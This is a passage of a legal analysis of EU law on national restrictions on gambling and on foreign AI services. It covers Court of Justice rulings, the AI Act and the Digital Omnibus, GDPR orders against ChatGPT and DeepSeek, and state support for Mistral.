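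The Court found the restrictions justified and proportionate, and again left the state to choose its level of protection. In *Some News on the Legality of Spatial Restrictions on Gambling*, Delhomme saw little new in the judgment and noted that the Court ruled without an opinion from an Advocate General, the independent adviser who proposes an answer in harder cases. He thought the judgment highlighted the key role of evidence and of how a government states its law's objective.

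But the Court did not decide whether public gambling venues could be exempt from restrictions on private halls. The exemption covered the distance rules, the licence freeze, the advertising limits and the access checks, according to the questions in EUR-Lex's *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen des Tribunal Superior de Justicia de la Comunidad Valenciana* (2024). It was one of the companies' main complaints, as Ara's *European courts approve banning betting shops near schools* (2025) reported. The Court declared the question inadmissible because the Valencian judges had not defined a public gambling venue or set out which rules applied to one, as Ordóñez Solís explains in *Crónica de la Jurisprudencia del Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea* (2026).

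The Valencian High Court later rejected the companies' claims in five rulings, according to Diari València's *TSJCV Upholds Botànic's Restrictions on Betting Houses and Gaming Arcades*. It saw no inequality in treating arcades and betting shops differently from other venues, because gambling had increased in the arcades and betting shops. The consistency test requires this kind of reason, but the reason would fail if gambling had grown just as quickly in the exempt venues, which the Court of Justice never had to consider.

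### Online slots in Germany

*European Lotto and Betting*, decided on 16 April 2026, concerned a German player's lost stakes, in a dispute where a Maltese court had to apply German law. Between June 2019 and July 2021 the player had used online slot machines and secondary lotteries, which are bets on the result of a lottery run by someone else. Germany banned both at the time, but allowed online betting on sport and horse races and some online sales of lottery tickets. The Maltese judge also noted that slot machines were everywhere in German arcades, restaurants and casinos. This raised the question of whether Germany was really worried about slot machines.

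The Court rejected each of the judge's doubts. Germany could allow slot machines in arcades and ban them online because online gambling is riskier. According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, online players are alone and anonymous, can play at any hour without social control, and include young and vulnerable people attracted by the games. The strong demand for online slots did not prove that the ban had failed, because the ban might have kept just as many players in arcades and away from websites.

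Sports betting also appeals to fewer people than online slot machines and is limited by the number of matches, whereas anyone can play online slots almost without limit (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case Law Digest*, 2026). The companies' Maltese licences did not help them either, even assuming that Malta had the same aims as Germany.

Schleswig-Holstein had argued in 2010 that it could not control federal policy on slot machines. It was more lenient than the other Länder on online slots, and licensed them before joining the others' treaty in February 2013. The Court did not think this made German policy inconsistent, because the scheme was brief and the few licences that outlasted it were valid only in Schleswig-Holstein.

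At the end of 2019 the Länder agreed to license online slots, poker and casino games from July 2021. They told their authorities to concentrate until then on operators who seemed likely to evade the future rules as well. The companies' best argument was that, by doing so, the Länder had admitted that licences could protect players, so the ban had gone further than necessary.

According to the extracts in Zunzunegui and Munemura, the Court agreed that judges must take a dynamic view, but held that a change in the law does not by itself discredit the old law. The change might be controlled expansion, since Germany said it had acted because of the heavy demand for online slots and the parallel market that served that demand. The period of tolerance seemed intended to make the transition orderly, and could not by itself make the earlier ban inconsistent.

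The Court did not count the demand for online slots against the ban, but accepted that it helped to justify replacing the ban with licences. Although a sceptic might doubt that any state could fail such a test, a government can reasonably try a ban, find that too many people ignore it and turn to licences. If judges treated every reform as an admission that the old law was unjustified, governments would have a reason never to reform.

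As in the Valencian case, the Court did not scrutinise the state's own business. The Länder allowed only public bodies and companies that they controlled to organise lotteries, and the Maltese judge observed that German courts had left open since 2017 whether this monopoly was justified. The Court did not settle that question. Germany had explained that secondary lotteries were prohibited for everybody, including public operators, so the monopoly had no bearing on the player's claim. The Maltese judge had also supplied nothing to suggest that the German rules discriminated against foreign firms.

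### Has the Court retreated?

There is a good case that it has. Controlled expansion began as a way to fight crime, and within three years it also covered addiction, the aim it most obviously contradicts. Some recent judgments also favour governments. In December 2018 the Court upheld Italy's single concession for its Lotto game, and CMS's *European Court of Justice rules in favour of Italy’s Lotto concession model* describes that ruling as strong support for exclusive concessions generally. The Court later found no inconsistency in the Valencia and Germany cases. In 2010 it had told German judges that slot-machine arcades could undermine a monopoly on sports betting, but by 2026 those arcades no longer counted against Germany.

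The difference between the two German cases explains their results. In 2010 Germany was restricting a safer product while expanding riskier ones. In the 2026 case it had banned online slots, the riskier product, while allowing sports betting, the safer one. Only the second policy makes sense for a government that cares about addiction. The Court had also already accepted in *Carmen Media* that a state may ban gambling online while allowing it offline, so the 2026 ruling does little to weaken the 2010 one.

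The Court has also continued to rule against states whose reasons looked like pretexts. In *Pfleger* and *Berlington*, both decided after 2010, it told national judges to find out whether the government was trying to raise money. In *Unibet International* (2017), Hungary had favoured operators who had already run gambling in the country for ten years when it awarded online gambling concessions. The Court held that this discriminated against operators from other member states. Hungary's rule is about as close as the gambling cases come to a state favouring a domestic champion.

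Any retreat from the Court's 2010 position is also hard to measure, because that position was not settled. The Court decided *Ladbrokes* in June of that year and the German monopoly cases in September, with quite different emphases. Kaburakis (2011) described the application of EU law to gambling as "problematic and fairly inconsistent", both among national courts and at the Court of Justice.

The test seems to have changed less than the cases that reach the Court. The Court has deferred to governments on their aims since *Läärä*, and governments now know they can pass by writing down their aim, regulating their operators' advertising and pointing to an illegal market. Many of the remaining cases depend on the file that the national court sends. In the 2010 German cases, the judges had made detailed findings on advertisements, casinos and slot machines. In the Valencian case, the judges did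 not explain what a public gambling venue was, so the Court did not consider whether a region that limits private gambling on health grounds may exempt its own venues.

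## What room does the AI Act leave for national restrictions?

The Court decided the gambling cases under the Treaty because the EU has never adopted common rules on gambling. Even the e-Commerce Directive, the EU's 2000 law on online services, excludes games of chance played for money. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2025), which advised the Court on betting videos on YouTube, starts from this lack of harmonisation. By contrast, the AI Act regulates AI directly, and the directive covers most AI services that people use online. The legality of many national limits on AI will therefore not depend on whether the state was consistent.

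### Why the Treaty often drops out

*Hedley Lomas* (1996) shows that once common EU rules are complete, courts judge national restrictions against those rules instead of the Treaty. Britain had refused a licence to export live sheep to Spain because it believed Spanish slaughterhouses were ignoring an EU directive on stunning animals. The Treaty lets states restrict trade to protect the health and life of animals, but the Court held that Britain could not use this exception because the directive already dealt with the problem. It also held that Britain could not act on its own to correct another state's failures.

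Where the EU has completely harmonised an area, its legislators have set the level of protection, so a stricter national rule fails even if it is proportionate and consistent.

The AI Act is based on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU replace diverging national laws for the sake of the single market. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, legislators acted partly because they feared states would adopt their own AI rules and fragment that market. Recital 1, part of the Act's preamble, prevents states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

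The Act mainly regulates providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. Deployers use a system under their own authority, as a hospital or a bank might. The Act also covers providers from third countries under Article 2(1), which is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

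*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) argues that the Act's duties on providers are both a minimum and a maximum, so a state may not demand more of them. That seems right for high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit assessment, on which the Act imposes detailed duties.

The Act's effect on national restrictions is less certain for the many systems it hardly touches. Smuha notes that a system outside the Act's risk categories faces no new requirements. The legislators may have meant to keep such systems free of restrictions everywhere, or to leave them to the member states. Recital 1 suggests that they meant to keep them free of restrictions. But recitals help judges interpret a law and are not binding by themselves, and no article of the Act repeats the recital's ban on national restrictions in general terms. No known judgment settles the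 question.

The Act explicitly authorises few national restrictions. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. Articles 5(5) and 26(10) allow stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Since legislators listed these exceptions, they probably meant to rule out other national restrictions, which supports the broad reading of recital 1.

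The Act does not restrict the promotion of domestic AI in the same way. Gill-Pedro points out that the EU can support and coordinate industrial policy but cannot harmonise it. A government can therefore still back a home AI company largely as it chooses, subject to EU state aid rules, even though it has lost most of its freedom to impose safety rules on foreign ones.

### Acting against a risky system

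A state may still act against a particular AI system under Articles 79 to 83. Each state has a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. The authority may provisionally ban or restrict the system on its own territory only if the company fails to do enough. It must then notify the Commission and the other states.

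Under Article 81, reproduced in DATUREX's *Union safeguard procedure*, other authorities then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans outright. If one objects, or if the Commission thinks the measure breaches EU law, the Commission consults the company and the authority that took the measure. It must decide whether the measure is justified within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it finds the measure unjustified, the state must withdraw it. If it approves, every member state must take appropriate action against the system.

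The other articles cover less typical cases:

- Article 80 applies when a provider has wrongly classed its system as not high-risk.
- Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is dangerous anyway. The Commission reviews these measures too.
- Article 83 deals with formal defects, such as a missing CE mark, the label that shows conformity with EU product rules. If the provider does not correct the defect, the authority must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

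The EU's general regulation on market surveillance requires authorities to use their powers proportionately, state exact reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. Gill-Pedro expects the Court to go further and treat Article 79 as an exception to free movement. The Court would then read it strictly, and the state would have to prove that its measure was necessary. He acknowledges that this is a prediction, since Article 79 did not yet apply when he wrote, but it fits how the Court has treated other exceptions. A system that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply unless the authority rebuts that presumption. The company can also invoke its freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter.

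A government that used this procedure only against foreign companies would quickly run into trouble. The authority's duty to evaluate applies regardless of where a provider comes from, so ignoring the same defect in a domestic system would be hard to reconcile with the Act. The foreign provider's home state could object, and its strongest evidence would be the domestic system still on sale. In deciding whether the measure is "justified", the Commission would then consider much the same question as under the consistency test.

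### Who supervises the chatbots

This procedure does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on providers of such models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities may ask it to step in but cannot enforce these rules themselves. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. In its rules on these evaluations, the Commission cites proportionality as a reason to specify in advance how a provider must give access.

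Until 2026, a national authority might still have acted against a chatbot without restricting the underlying model, because a chatbot is an AI system and not a model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely removed that option. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group provides both. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

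National authorities keep some cases, particularly in sectors with specialised supervision, and they still supervise most deployers. Otherwise they have to ask the AI Office to act, and it has four months to tell them whether it will.

If a government wants to limit a foreign chatbot on AI safety grounds, the decision belongs to an office in Brussels. The same office supervises the government's domestic champion if that company runs a chatbot on its own model. A smaller domestic company that builds its product on another company's model remains under national supervision. Supervision therefore depends on who made the model, regardless of the company's nationality.

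### What the Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (CADE Project, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026), days before most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. The technical standards and many national authorities were behind schedule.

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also gave providers of generative AI that was on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to mark its output as artificial. It did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Omnibus also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their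 consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Authorities cannot order companies to comply with the delayed duties before December 2027, so until then they have little to enforce against a bad hiring tool beyond the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules. Article 82 does not help much either, because it concerns high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the articles that define them.

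A state probably cannot fill the gap with a temporary law of its own. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and the legislators chose to delay the duties to spare companies the cost. A national law that imposed them early would undo that choice. Still, a government could reply that, under recital 1, the Act is meant to ensure a high level of protection as well as free movement, and that nobody is providing that protection for now.

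### National security

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' competence over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An ordinary chatbot is not such a system, so a government that wants to keep one out on national security grounds has to rely on its own competence.

If the AI Act does not govern a restriction, the Treaty freedoms and their exceptions may apply again, and with them the proportionality test. Separate case law covers how closely judges review a plea of national security. A government whose safety rule would fail under the Act still has a reason to call it a security rule.

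### Opting out under Article 114

Article 114 TFEU, the Act's legal basis, lets a state depart from harmonised rules, but the conditions are poorly suited to AI. They depend on whether the state is keeping an existing rule or introducing a new one.

Under paragraph 4, a state may keep a rule it already had when the EU harmonised the field, if the rule is justified by the major needs in Article 36 or by protection of the environment or the working environment. In a 2003 case that Denmark brought over food additives, the Court accepted that a state may justify such a rule by assessing the risk differently from the EU's legislators. This is fairly generous, but few states had AI safety laws to keep when the Act was adopted in June 2024.

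Paragraph 5, which governs new rules, is far narrower. The state must have new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment. The rule must respond to a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU acted. Public security, consumer protection and the protection of children are not accepted grounds. Upper Austria tried to use paragraph 5 to ban genetically modified crops from its territory. The Commission refused, and the Court upheld the refusal in 2007 because Austria had shown neither new evidence nor a problem specific to it.

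Most concerns about AI would not justify a new national restriction either. A model that helps people write malicious software does so equally in Riga and Lisbon, and the harm has nothing to do with the environment or the workplace. A new rule on AI that monitors factory workers might come closer to qualifying, but Article 2(11) of the Act already gives states a simpler way to adopt one.

A state that relies on either paragraph must notify the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject the rule and may extend the period in complex cases. If it does not answer in time, the rule counts as approved. Under paragraph 6, the Commission checks whether the rule is "a means of arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade" and whether it obstructs the single market. If a law limited foreign AI companies but exempted a domestic champion, the Commission would have to consider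 that exemption in its review.

The Commission must consider changing the EU law for all member states when it approves a national rule (paragraph 7), and proposing new measures when a state reports a specific public health problem in a harmonised field (paragraph 8). If a state abuses these powers, the Commission or another state may take the matter directly to the Court of Justice (paragraph 9). Paragraph 10 provides for safeguard clauses in EU laws, which let states act provisionally for non-economic reasons, subject to EU review. Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act follow that model.

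### Data protection orders

The AI Act does not displace the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, and the Omnibus restates this in a new version of Article 2(7). Chatbots process personal data during training and whenever somebody types in a name. Article 58 of the GDPR allows a national data protection authority to limit or ban that processing, which can take a service offline nationwide.

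A national authority's freedom to act depends on where the company is established. If the company's main establishment is in a member state, that state's authority takes the lead, and other authorities can act alone only in urgent cases, usually for no more than three months. If the company has no establishment in the EU, each authority can act on its own territory. A foreign newcomer with no EU establishment is therefore more exposed to national restrictions than a large American company with an Irish subsidiary.

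According to recital 129 of the GDPR, each order must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and national courts can review it. The regulation's "consistency mechanism" makes authorities in different states apply the GDPR in the same way, but it does not test whether a government pursues one aim in all its policies.

A government cannot simply use this route as a substitute for AI safety law, because data protection authorities are independent of ministers and their orders must rest on a breach of the GDPR. Collecting users' conversations without a legal basis would be a breach, but giving dangerous advice about chemistry would not, unless the advice also involved somebody's personal data. If an authority pursued only foreign chatbots over practices that the home company shared, the foreign companies could complain of unequal treatment.

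### The law of the home state

The home-state rule of the e-Commerce Directive bars other member states from restricting an online service for reasons within the "coordinated field", which covers nearly any requirement for starting or running such a service. A chatbot that a company in Paris offers to users in Rome would normally be subject only to French and EU law. The exceptions include tax, gambling and data protection, as Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* notes, so the rule does not apply to a GDPR order.

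Austria tested the rule with a 2021 law on illegal content that applied to large communication platforms wherever they were based. The Austrian regulator decided that the law covered Google Ireland, Meta's Irish company and TikTok. On 9 November 2023, the Court held in *Google Ireland* (C-376/22) that a state may not impose such general and abstract duties on providers from other member states, as Agence Europe's *Member States may not subject communication platforms established in another European State* reported. Article 3(4) of the directive permits exceptions only for measures against "a given" service, which excludes measures against a whole category of services.

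A national law is not exempt from the home-state rule just because the government says it enforces an EU law. PYMNTS describes cases in which Italy, citing the EU's regulation on fairness for businesses that use online platforms, required foreign platforms to join a national register, describe their finances and ownership, and help pay for their supervision. The Court again applied the home-state rule. A state that adds its own registration duties or fees to the AI Act would face the same objection.

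The Court returned to the subject in *WebGroup Czech Republic* (C-188/24) on 16 June 2026. French criminal law forbids anyone to let minors see pornography, and a decree empowered the French regulator to order websites to check their users' ages. Two Czech companies, which run the sites XVideos and XNXX, argued that only Czech law applied to them. The ruling was only a partial victory for France, although the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites* (2026), suggests a full one.

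According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the Court held that criminal law, although general, is within the coordinated field, so applying the French rule to Czech companies restricted their freedom. France could not impose its general duty on providers in other member states, but the individual notices its regulator had sent to the two companies could be lawful. Age checks were proportionate if a site had not taken the protective measures required by the EU's directive on audiovisual media. Before sending the notices, France had to ask the Czech Republic to act and then tell both it and the Commission of its plans, unless the matter was urgent. The Court left it to the French Council of State, which had referred the case, to check whether France had met the conditions.

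A national law requiring every chatbot to check its users' ages could bind domestic companies, but it could bind a company in another member state only after the authorities had gone through the required steps for that company. *Frankreich darf Pornoseiten zu Alterskontrollen zwingen* (Köver, 2026) quotes Simeon de Brouwer of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who expects national age limits for social media to meet the same obstacle.

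Sousa (2026) explains in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability* that the directive requires a government to single out the service it restricts. This contrasts oddly with the Treaty cases, under which a government is unwise to name one foreign company in a rule. The reasons the directive permits are public policy, public health, public security and consumer protection.

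The directive does not mention the consistency test. But in a 2020 case about a Dutch online pharmacy with French customers, the Court said that the directive's conditions of necessity and proportionality largely overlap with those of the Treaty, and that its case law on the Treaty should guide judges. It is a small step to infer that a state that orders a foreign chatbot to protect minors, while its own national champion does not protect them, would struggle to show that its order was suitable. This argument helps only companies established in the EU, since the directive does not protect services that come directly from a third country.

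### Notifying drafts: Italy's AI law

Under Directive 2015/1535, a government must usually notify the Commission of draft rules that specifically target online services, then wait three months before adopting them. The Commission and other states can comment on the draft. If one of them issues a "detailed opinion" that the draft would obstruct the single market, the wait grows to four months and the state must report how it will respond. The state can still adopt the rule afterwards, but it risks a lawsuit. If it fails to notify the draft, national judges must refuse to apply the rule against a company, even if the rule is sensible.

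Italy's government approved an AI bill in April 2024 and notified it to the Commission, which responded with a detailed opinion that November. According to Italian press reports, the Commission asked Italy to adopt the Act's definitions, remove labelling rules that overlapped with Article 50 of the Act, and not restrict systems the Act does not class as high-risk. The last request suggests the Commission reads recital 1 broadly and thinks the Act protects even systems on which it imposes no duties from national restrictions.

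The bill became Law 132/2025 in September 2025. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. Parliament also dropped a clause, added during the bill's passage, that would have required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy.

Italy kept limits on users, though. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work and must tell their clients about it, and judges must decide cases themselves. A foreign provider can sell the same product in Italy as anywhere else, but some customers are allowed to do less with it. It is unclear whether recital 1, which mentions "use", allows even these limits. The law also directs public purchasing platforms to favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres, so the state can still influence the market as a customer.

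### Can a public body simply decline to use an AI system?

Gill-Pedro thinks a public body can go beyond the Act's requirements when deciding whether to use an AI system, and that EU law barely regulates that choice. Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers, mostly public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. He reads that duty as a minimum. In one of his examples, a council is considering an AI spam filter, for which the Act requires no assessment. The council assesses the risk anyway because it fears the filter might discard emails from people who are suicidal or mentally ill. Nothing in the Act should prevent this, and the council may also decide not to install the filter.

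He draws on *Keck* (1993), a French case about supermarkets that resold goods at a loss, to explain why a provider could not challenge that decision. The Court held that rules on how goods are sold ("selling arrangements"), unlike rules on the goods themselves, do not restrict trade if they affect domestic and imported products equally. Gill-Pedro argues that a refusal to deploy AI resembles a selling arrangement and is also an ordinary customer choice. He gives the example of a Swedish university that puts more vegetarian food on its menu, which does not need to consult Swedish meat producers even though they would like people to eat more meat.

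The argument is convincing for the council and its spam filter, since nobody has a right to a customer and a duty on public bodies to buy AI would be absurd. The comparison with *Keck* is weaker, because *Keck* concerned goods and most AI reaches its users as a service. In *Alpine Investments* (1995), the Court declined to extend the exception to a Dutch ban on cold-calling to sell financial products, because the ban also made it harder for firms to reach customers in other states. Gill-Pedro's point about customers does not need the analogy and might be stronger without it.

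The limits he places on his own argument matter more. He accepts that it fails if a decision treats imported and domestic systems differently, if it amounts to a complete ban, or if a state's public bodies coordinate their choices in a way that divides the market or protects domestic companies. If a ministry told every public office to use the national champion's chatbot instead of foreign ones, that would no longer be a single customer's choice, and it would come close to the *Buy Irish* campaign.

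Procurement law raises a further objection, which Gill-Pedro does not discuss. A council that rejects a Spanish system and buys a domestic one is awarding a contract, and above certain values EU law requires equal treatment of bidders from all member states. Below those values, Treaty principles can still apply if companies from other member states would be interested. His exemption therefore protects a public body that wants less AI, but gives little protection to one that wants domestic AI.

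### Which law applies to which limit

| National limit | Governing law | Who reviews it | Can the consistency test apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safety duties for AI providers | AI Act, read with recital 1 | National courts and the Court of Justice; the Commission may sue | Rarely, because the rule fails for conflict with the Act |
| Withdrawal of a non-compliant or dangerous AI system | AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | National courts; the Commission in the safeguard procedures | Indirectly, when the Commission asks whether the measure is justified |
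| Limit on a general-purpose model, or on its developer's own chatbot, under the AI Act | AI Act, Articles 75 and 88 | The AI Office takes the decision and the EU courts review it | No, because there is no national measure to test |
| Old or new national rule that departs from the Act | Article 114(4) to (10) TFEU | The Commission, then the EU courts | In substance, through the bar on disguised trade restrictions |
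| Ban on processing personal data | GDPR | National courts; the European Data Protection Board settles disputes between authorities | Not as such, though unequal treatment is an objection |
| Order against an online service from another member state | e-Commerce Directive, Article 3(4) | National courts and the Court of Justice; the Commission examines the notification | Probably, as part of proportionality |
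| Restriction for national security | Article 2(3) of the AI Act, then the Treaty | National courts and the Court of Justice | Possibly, depending on how closely judges look |
| Public body's refusal to use an AI system | None for a single neutral refusal; otherwise procurement law and the Treaty | National courts and the Court of Justice | Yes, if the state coordinates refusals or favours home companies |
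| Rule on a matter that no EU law harmonises | Articles 34, 49 and 56 TFEU | National courts and the Court of Justice | Yes, in full |

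## What have governments restricted, and which AI companies have they backed?

Of the laws in that table, national authorities have used the GDPR most visibly against foreign AI services. Some governments have also banned certain products from their officials' devices, citing security. No EU state is known to have barred a foreign model from its market because of what the model can do, such as helping people design weapons. National AI safety limits on foreign companies are therefore still largely hypothetical, but governments already support domestic AI, and some of that support is large.

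### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Citing the GDPR, it objected that OpenAI had not explained how it used people's data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, made changes and reopened the service on 28 April.

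After another year and a half of investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

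The court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and, PPC Land reports, did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the alleged violations, but it had based its European operations in an Irish company by the time of the fine, so the Irish authority was the lead regulator. The judgment concerned the fine, not the original ban, which had ended three years earlier. No court is known to have considered whether the ban was proportionate.

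The Garante has acted against other companies too. In February 2023 it stopped Replika, an American companion chatbot, from processing Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined the chatbot's developer €5 million. In November 2024 it formally warned an Italian publisher, GEDI, over a plan to share its newspapers' content with OpenAI.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a free chatbot in January 2025 that quickly topped the download charts. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what data they collected, from where and for what purpose. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days later the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again under the GDPR and with immediate effect. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. The order is not known to have been lifted or reviewed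 by a court.

German regulators acted less directly, through the app stores. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, concluded that DeepSeek was sending users' data to China without the safeguards required by Article 46(1) of the GDPR. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to make the transfers lawful, stop them, or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the notice procedure in Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). Her counterparts in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen joined her, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google*.

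Such a notice obliges a platform to review the content, but the platform decides what to do. In August, Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and the Berlin office had heard nothing from Apple, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticises the method because it leaves two private companies to judge a complicated GDPR dispute, and because a non-binding notice could be enough for an app to count as illegal in one member state and lawful in the next.

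### Officials' devices

On 9 July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products, but only within the state administration, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency. It reasoned that the Chinese state could obtain DeepSeek's data because Chinese companies have to cooperate with it. Earlier that year, the Netherlands had told its civil servants not to use DeepSeek on their work devices, under a policy covering apps from countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Dutch. Neither government is known to have reversed its decision. Outside the EU, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia had also acted against DeepSeek by June 2025, according to The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025).

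When a government bans an app from its own devices, it acts as an employer and a customer. Czech and Dutch citizens can still use DeepSeek at home, and private companies can still buy it. The European Commission took a similar step in February 2023, when it ordered its staff to remove TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from their work phones.

### Funding development

Governments support AI companies in at least three ways: they fund development, buy products for state use, and encourage the public to use them. The distinction matters because, in the gambling cases, encouraging consumers counted most heavily against a government.

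France is the best-documented example of public funding for AI. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) reports that the state had put €360 million into AI research centres by 2025. On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced another €655 million for AI. The money comes through France 2030, a public investment programme, and is meant for infrastructure, computing capacity, research, technology companies and strategic industries, according to Maddyness. The government did not say how much each would receive. The €109 billion that France announced at its AI summit in Paris in February 2025 was private investment.

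Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that makes language models and the chatbot Le Chat, is the company the French government most often presents as Europe's answer to the American laboratories. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* describes Mistral as the most obvious beneficiary of France's AI ambitions and reports that it was in funding talks at a valuation of €20 billion. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, owns a stake in the company. A member of the French parliament complained in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that Mistral's main investors were not European.

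Other states spread their money more widely. Germany's research ministry set out more than €1.6 billion of AI spending in a 2023 action plan. The federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia together paid half the cost of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich with a budget of about €500 million. Italy's 2025 AI law allows the state to invest up to €1 billion of venture capital in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. In 2023 the Dutch economy ministry gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a language model built by three public and non-profit organisations.

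The EU paid for the other half of JUPITER. It also funds "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a few "gigafactories", much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. French companies are competing to host one. The EU is also providing more than half of the €37.4 million budget of OpenEuroLLM, a consortium led from Charles University in Prague that is building open models for Europe's languages.

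### Buying for the state

In November 2025 DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, agreed to test Mistral's proprietary models in government software until June 2026 (DINUM, 2025). The models were to run on dedicated machines that met SecNumCloud, a demanding French security standard, in collaboration with the French cloud company Outscale. *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by DITP, the state's modernisation office, reports that DINUM distributed 10,000 licences for an AI assistant between December 2025 and June 2026. Mistral hopes eventually to make Le Chat available to all 5.7 million public servants in France, according to its *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026).

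In June, Lecornu went further and promised a single "sovereign" conversational assistant for about a million of the state's 2.6 million employees by the end of 2026. The government did not name a supplier, though several accounts treat this as a rollout of Mistral's model. According to the same parliamentary question, the government had not said who would host the assistant either.

Lecornu explained France's approach by saying, "We cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers," as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *France to Invest €655 Mln in AI, Set Up Common Chatbot*. Four days after a US export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide, he warned that partners could cut off access, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). Alongside the new funding, France announced that it would replace Palantir,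 the American data-analysis company, in sensitive government work, which hurts a foreign supplier without banning its products.

The French state appears to have spent modest sums on AI for its own use so far. IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by three government inspectorates, gives €8.7 million for the digital directorate between 2023 and 2025, €26.2 million for the ministries and €18.7 million for France Travail, the employment agency. The armed forces buy separately. They notified Mistral of a three-year framework contract in December 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout*. The defence ministry's AI budget was €130 million in 2024, and Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that the ministry planned to double it.

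German governments have worked with both German and French AI companies. Baden-Württemberg, one of the German states whose regulators reported DeepSeek, developed F13, a text assistant for its officials, with Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. In November 2025, the French and German governments announced a plan with the French company Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI to public administrations in both countries.

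### Urging the public to use a product

There is little evidence of governments urging the public to use domestic chatbots. The clearest example is from before the Paris summit in February 2025, when President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Le Chat instead of ChatGPT. The German Länder paid to advertise their lotteries, but no EU government is known to have done the same for a domestic chatbot.

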